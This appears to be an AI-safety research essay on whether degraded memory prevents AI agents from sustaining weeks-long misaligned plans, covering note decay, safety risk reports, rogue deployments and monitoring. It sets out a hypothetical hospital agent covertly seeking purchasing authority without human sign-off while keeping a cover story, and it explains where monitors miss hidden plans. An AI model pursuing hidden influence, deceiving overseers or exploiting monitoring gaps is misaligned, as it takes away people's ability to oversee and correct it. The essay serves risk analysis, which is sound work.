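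An agent can't recover its plan by working it out again when several courses of action are equally good and it has to stick to one. For example, an agent replacing a company's customer database could first convert either the data or the programs that use the data, but it must not switch between the two. In this case, it can tell from the half-converted files which option it chose. But an agent seeking support for a proposal might offer the finance department a smaller budget or the legal department a stricter contract. If it makes one offer on Monday and reasons afresh on Thursday, it may promise the second department something that breaks its promise to the first. The goal doesn't determine which offer to make, so the agent can't work out its earlier choice from the goal or its weights. It needs a record in its notes or the messages it sent.

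Degraded memory therefore usually does not prevent a plan from lasting for weeks if the work itself leaves a record of what was done. It can when the plan depends on reasons or commitments that nobody wrote down.

### Whether notes decay faster than agents repair them

Notes can get worse with use, but agents also find and correct mistakes, and they tend to correct more when there are more to find. The useful question is therefore how many faulty entries remain once agents correct mistakes as fast as new ones appear.

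A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose that each day a share d of the correct entries becomes faulty, whether through loss, distortion or a change in the world, and that the agent repairs a share r of the faulty ones. The faulty share W then settles at

W = d / (d + r).

The table assumes that the notes start out accurate and that 2% of the correct entries become faulty each day.

| Faulty entries repaired each day | Faulty after one week | Faulty after four weeks | Faulty in the long run |
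|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 2% | 12% | 34% | 50% |
| None | 13% | 43% | 100% |

These rates are assumed rather than measured, but they illustrate why short tests reveal so little about slow feedback. An agent that repairs a tenth of its faulty entries each day looks much like one that repairs none after one week (10% against 13%), but the gap is large after four weeks.

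In software, a test can expose a wrong belief within minutes, so much of the work belongs near the top of the table. Social and political aims belong near the bottom because feedback can be much slower. If an official says "interesting idea", for example, the agent may not find out whether they were persuaded or just polite until a vote two months later. The model's results for the lower rows are also too optimistic, because it ignores that false entries tend to produce others.

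An agent can look for feedback instead of waiting for it, by rereading its correspondence or asking people where they stand. This takes time, and an agent that is hiding its purpose risks revealing it whenever it asks. A raw log lets the agent recover entries that a summary lost or distorted, but it cannot show that somebody has since changed their mind.

Feedback also works only if the agent responds to it. Anthropic listed as one of Opus 4.6's weaknesses that it "struggles to revise under new information". Quick feedback would not have been enough for an agent with that weakness, though newer models may be better at revising.

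### Whether the damage reaches what the plan needs

A plan can survive the loss of most of an agent's notes if the entries it depends on remain. Those entries may be lost too, because agents tend to lose information that nothing in their current work reminds them of, and plans often depend on such information. The unfinished experiment in the AI Village may be an example. A false entry can also make a plan fail by marking a necessary step as finished.

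The strongest reply is that the core of a plan is short. A goal, the current stage and the next five steps might take 300 tokens, which is 3% of the 10,000-token summary in the illustration. The harness can protect this text from compaction by pinning it, as it does with rules.

An exact copy protects the goal better than it protects the steps. The goal can stay the same for a month, but somebody has to update the current stage and the next steps, and each update can introduce a mistake. An exact copy also doesn't guarantee that the agent will interpret it correctly, as the misread request for movie titles showed, or act on it at the right moment, as the duplicate messages in the AI Village showed.

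Plans that involve many people need far more than a short text. Notes on 100 people at 500 tokens each would take 50,000 tokens, five times the length of the summary. That is still only a twentieth of a million-token window, so an agent could keep the notes in a file and read all of it when needed. Keeping them accurate is harder. If a decision depends on five entries and faults are independent, all five are correct about 80% of the time when 4% of entries are faulty, about 40% when 16% are, and about 12% when 34% are. Because of these faults, an agent that remembers its goal correctly might still approach the wrong person with the wrong offer.

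### A codebase, a business and an institution

The premises apply very differently to three plans that could each take weeks. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| | Finishing a codebase | Running a business | Gaining influence over an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records outside the agent's notes | Code, tests, lists of errors | Stock, accounts, inbox | Emails, minutes, calendars |
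| Knowledge that may exist only in notes | Reasons for design choices, failed attempts | Judgments about suppliers and customers | People's motives, unwritten promises, any hidden aim |
| Delay before a mistake shows | Minutes to days | Days to weeks | Weeks to months, sometimes never |
| Longest run described so far | 14.5 weeks, with people directing the work | Several months, with people stepping in | None |
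| Likely effect of degraded notes | Repeated work and unfinished details | Lower profits | Contradictions and badly chosen approaches |

Degraded memory does little to stop agents from finishing a codebase. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without access to the source code. Agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but they may need far less time than people do, so this does not show that an agent can work unattended for weeks. However, the GitHub project, whose code served as a record of its progress, did last for months. Agents on such a project can still lose track of an intention that no test checks, like the one behind Bun's temporary storage limit.

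Running a business is harder, though much of what the agent needs is in the accounts and the inbox. The agent can soon spot a bad price from sales figures. It can learn less from them about whether a supplier is honest or a customer will come back, so errors about people last longer than errors about stock. Ordinary business software can hold much of this information, as the later phase of Project Vend suggests. An agent with poor notes would probably earn less than it could but still pursue the same goal.

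In the third plan, a hypothetical agent that handles correspondence for a hospital group spends eight weeks trying to persuade a committee to let it approve purchases without a human signature. It has to learn who decides, find out what worries each member, offer help to some members, and raise the proposal when its supporters are present. The inbox records what the agent wrote and the minutes record how people voted, but neither records why a member agreed or which favour that member expects in return.

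The argument from degraded memory is strongest here, because the committee members also remember what the agent told them. If it tells the chief pharmacist in the second week that a person will always review large orders, and tells the finance director in the sixth week that nobody will need to, the two can compare what they heard. A programmer's agent that forgets a decision usually just repeats some work, but this agent may permanently lose their trust. If it is also concealing its aim, it has to keep its cover story consistent, and it can't safely write down which parts are untrue.

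Still, degraded memory doesn't necessarily rule out a weeks-long plan, because the agent could follow a much simpler policy, such as always offering to take on more work and recommending that people rely on it. It wouldn't need to keep notes on anyone's motives to do this. If the agent is useful, the hospital may give it purchasing authority without the agent campaigning for it.

### Slow failures that need no plan

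Several well-known accounts of slow AI failure resemble that last possibility. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios in place of the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first, machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate and cause sudden breakdowns.

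The first scenario does not require an agent to keep accurate notes, because the pressure comes from what organizations reward. In the second, the tendency to seek influence could lie in the weights, which compaction does not change. An agent with poor memory might then seek influence less effectively, but it would still have the tendency.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a process that is even less like a plan. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society through current trends and incentives, even without overtly hostile AI or any single transformative advance. For example, a company might replace one department's staff with agents because a competitor has done so, and a ministry might do the same a year later. No agent has to know about both events, because the institutions themselves continue the change.

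Poor memory could slow this process, because employers will hesitate to hand over a job to an agent that forgets its instructions. That protection would shrink as products improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If that assumption holds, today's memory limits would at most delay the process.

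### Memory limits as a reason for low risk

Anthropic's February 2026 report is the clearest example of a safety argument that uses these limits. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", in part because it judged that the model had limited ability to reason invisibly and to carry out complex long-term plans.

In a survey reproduced in the report, none of 16 Anthropic staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They said it had persistent gaps in handling week-long tasks "with typical ambiguity" and understanding an organization's priorities, and had difficulty maintaining context across large codebases.

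Anthropic also argued that a complex harmful plan would have trouble passing between copies of the model, or through compaction within one long session, without a person or a monitor noticing. This differs from the argument about degraded text, because a summary could preserve the plan perfectly and still expose it.

The company limited its reasoning to catastrophes that require a small number of serious and difficult acts of sabotage. The reasoning does not directly cover a large number of simple misaligned actions, such as an agent repeatedly doing poor work on safety research. An agent could do this from a disposition alone, without a stored plan, so the exception matches the weakness in the first premise.

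Anthropic did not present the limits as lasting, either. In the same report, it called its case against a high level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected near-future models to cross the relevant threshold. In April, an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview described the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to any finding about memory.

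The main argument had also changed. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised around eight claims, none of which is about memory or long-term planning. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's account of the report, calls this the most important claim, because much of the other evidence is that dangerous behaviour has not been seen. One of that account's arguments for low risk still rests on limited ability, because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models cannot yet do so.

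Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. "Capabilities" can include stealth, judgment and technical skill as well as memory, so this agreement does not establish that forgetting keeps the risk low. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

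In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months. To last for weeks, a rogue deployment would need some way to carry its work forward, which files and running programs could partly provide.

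This kind of assessment largely does not cover the hospital example. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's report, notes that the report excluded indirect undermining of human control. A finding that agents cannot maintain a robust rogue deployment therefore provides little evidence about an authorized agent that slowly gains influence through its ordinary work.

It is also hard to confirm before release that a model cannot sustain a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored use, and the company found long-running activity hard to test in a short period. A 24-hour review would end before the agent in the illustration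 had filled a million-token window once.

Progress since February has weakened the argument further. METR's latest time horizon is about a working week, which suggests that agents can now complete some week-long tasks. Those tasks come with clear instructions, so the result does not show that agents have closed the gap Anthropic's staff described in ordinary, ambiguous work. It is still reasonable to expect memory limits to make agents fail often at slow plans that depend on judging people. A safety case that relies on these limits would still need evidence from runs as long as the plans in question, gathered again for each new model.

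### Plans that an inspector can read

A plan stored as text leaves evidence. Anthropic notes that an agent inside the company can reach other copies of itself only through plain-text channels, such as code changes and internal messages, that software or employees monitor. If a large suspicious text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, a person would probably come across it. Anthropic expects most routes to catastrophe to take at least a few days to become irreversible, which leaves time to intervene.

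A longer plan gives monitoring software more chances to detect it. Suppose that the software inspects one in ten of an agent's context windows and recognizes a harmful plan in one in ten of those it inspects. The chance of detection is 1% per window, but it rises to 36% over a week (45 windows) and 84% over four weeks (180 windows). These figures assume that inspections are independent. In practice, a monitor that misses a plan once may miss the same wording every time, so the true figures could be much lower.

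Monitoring also has gaps. In February, Anthropic's automatic review of internal coding sessions covered at least 10% of the prompts from most users. For outside customers, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond voluntary reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions how much the company would notice even internally. He cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

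An inspector who reads the notes may also fail to recognize a plan. An honest assistant could write "build trust with the finance committee", and so could the agent in the hospital example. If the aim comes from the model's dispositions, the notes need to contain only ordinary working details and can leave out their purpose. To recognize the plan, an inspector would have to compare the notes with the agent's actions over several weeks.

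Some improvements would make an agent's memory harder for people to inspect. People cannot easily read OpenAI's encrypted summaries, and the computed values stored by Chai and colleagues' system are even less like readable notes. Ordinary files and searchable logs improve memory without this drawback, if the agent cannot delete or rewrite the log.

### Harm from forgetting alone

Degraded state can also cause harm when the agent has no plan of its own. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails was trying to tidy her inbox. If compaction removes a ban on sharing patient records from an agent's memory, one ordinary request is enough for the agent to break the ban, and this may happen within an hour. Memory too poor to support a plan for several weeks would make such accidents more likely.

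Anthropic's main misalignment assessment in the August report leaves out much of this harm. According to Mowshowitz, it covers intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Its definition of misalignment requires a computation that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. An agent that knowingly ignored a ban on deleting emails would meet this definition, but one that deleted them because its summary omitted the ban probably would not, even though the owner loses the same emails. Mowshowitz also cites the AI researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI that is not itself misaligned could still carelessly start other agents that turn out to be misaligned.

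In a large organization, forgetting might push many agents in the same direction. Summaries omit limits on the work more often than they omit the goal, as in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, so many agents could lose the same kind of instruction. If each agent lost random details instead, some of the effects would cancel out.

Suppose that 500 scheduling agents in a health service have to fill appointment slots but keep some free for urgent cases. If a third of them lose the instruction about urgent cases, about 167 will start to fill every slot. Completed appointments rise, so the managers' figures improve, but urgent patients wait longer. No agent intends this or has to remember anything for more than a day. This outcome resembles Christiano's scenario of getting what one can measure. The example is only an extrapolation, since Salle and colleagues studied individual coding sessions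 and not whole organizations.

Pinning the rules would prevent much of this, but it could also preserve a harmful goal if the agent could edit the pinned list. A harness can reduce that risk by letting only users edit the list and by keeping the agent's notes in files that people can inspect.
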